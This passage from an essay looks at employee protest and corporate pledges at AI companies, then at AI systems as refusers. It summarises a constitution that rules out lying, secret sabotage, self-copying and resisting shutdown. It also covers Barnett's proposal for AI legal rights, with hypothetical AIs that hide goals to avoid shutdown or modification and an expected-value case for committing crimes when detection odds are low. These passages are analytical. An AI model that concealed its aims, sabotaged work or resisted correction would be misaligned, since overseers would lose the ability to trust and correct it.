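| Google's pledge on weapons (2018) | Google | Withdrawn in 2025 |
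| Anthropic's commitment to pause (2023) | Anthropic | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| OpenAI's release of former staff (2024) | OpenAI, only if they agreed to new terms | Apparently still in effect |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI, but the attorneys general could challenge it | In effect but little tested |

Companies dropped both of the commitments they could withdraw on their own when competition made them harder to keep. The two that gave somebody else a legal right have survived, though they are newer and OpenAI has had less reason to break them. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect. People who win a concession should therefore try to get it into a contract, a court order or a statute while they still have leverage. California's protection for whistleblowers put some of what OpenAI's former employees wanted into statute.

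The choice of cases also makes protest look more effective than it is. People remember Maven because Google gave way. Far fewer remember that Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, the same summer to object to the company's sale of facial recognition to governments. Amazon kept selling the technology to the police for another two years.

People can overestimate how often protest works if they remember successes better than failures. Suppose employees start 100 protests and 10 succeed. If people remember 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, they will remember 8 successes and 9 failures, and conclude that protest works nearly half the time when the true rate is one in ten. Nobody has a full list of protests at AI companies, so their actual success rate is unknown.

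The public record also understates employees' influence, because it doesn't show when managers drop a plan, as they sometimes do, because they expect staff to object. The protest over Maven made Google wary of defence work for years, so counting only protests would miss part of its effect.

### AI systems as opponents

As AI takes over employees' work, they may lose the chance to refuse to do it. Soldiers and officials have sometimes brought down a government by refusing orders, but a ruler who could replace them with obedient machines would no longer need their consent. Anthropic raises this danger in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

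The constitution allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may raise concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may not lie to the people it works for, secretly do bad work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. For now it should also rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic does not think Claude's judgement is good enough. Claude can therefore object but cannot leave, and it has much less freedom than Rawls gave human protesters, who may openly break the law.

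The restrictions make sense while nobody can verify an AI's motives. If Claude wrongly refuses a task, someone will notice and can give the task to another system or a person. If it secretly sabotaged the task for what it thought was a good reason, the error might stay hidden, and nobody could tell the sabotage from ordinary misbehaviour. Anthropic admits that Claude will stay within these limits even when breaking them would be right. However, the constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and training may not reliably produce it.

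Matthew Barnett thinks the law should give AIs more ways to pursue their own aims. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett imagines AIs that have goals humans don't share but are too weak to take over. Such an AI has a strong reason to hide its goals if people will shut it down or modify it for revealing them. An AI that could own property, make contracts and sue could pursue its goals openly. An AI that wanted only to accumulate paperclips could earn money and buy them, and would avoid theft for fear of losing what it had. Barnett would combine these rights with technical controls and would not grant an AI every right it asked for.

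A commenter on the essay raises the main objection, that an AI has a motive to cheat wherever the law sets its limits. If AIs may own property but may not release a pathogen, an AI that would profit from a pandemic still has a reason to start one secretly. Most people obey the law partly because they care about fitting in, and an AI might not care about that. Barnett replies that people with very different aims usually manage to live together because laws and markets reward cooperation, and that most AIs would face similar incentives.

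Rights give an AI something to lose, as Barnett says, but Becker's reasoning about deterrence suggests that they deter it only if people can detect what it does. Suppose an AI would double its wealth if a crime succeeded and lose everything if it failed. With the commenter's figure of a 40% chance of getting caught, the AI would on average end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its starting wealth, so an AI that cared only about the average would commit the crime. It would obey the law only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%. An AI that owned nothing and expected its developers to shut it down anyway might take the risk at almost any odds.

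Rights also give an AI resources. An AI that obeyed the law because it was weak might stop once it became rich and capable, and by then people might be unable to take the rights back. A cautious trial could begin with something small, such as a fund that an AI could spend on its own aims but would forfeit if it deceived its developers. If the AI took the money and deceived them anyway, they would have lost very little.
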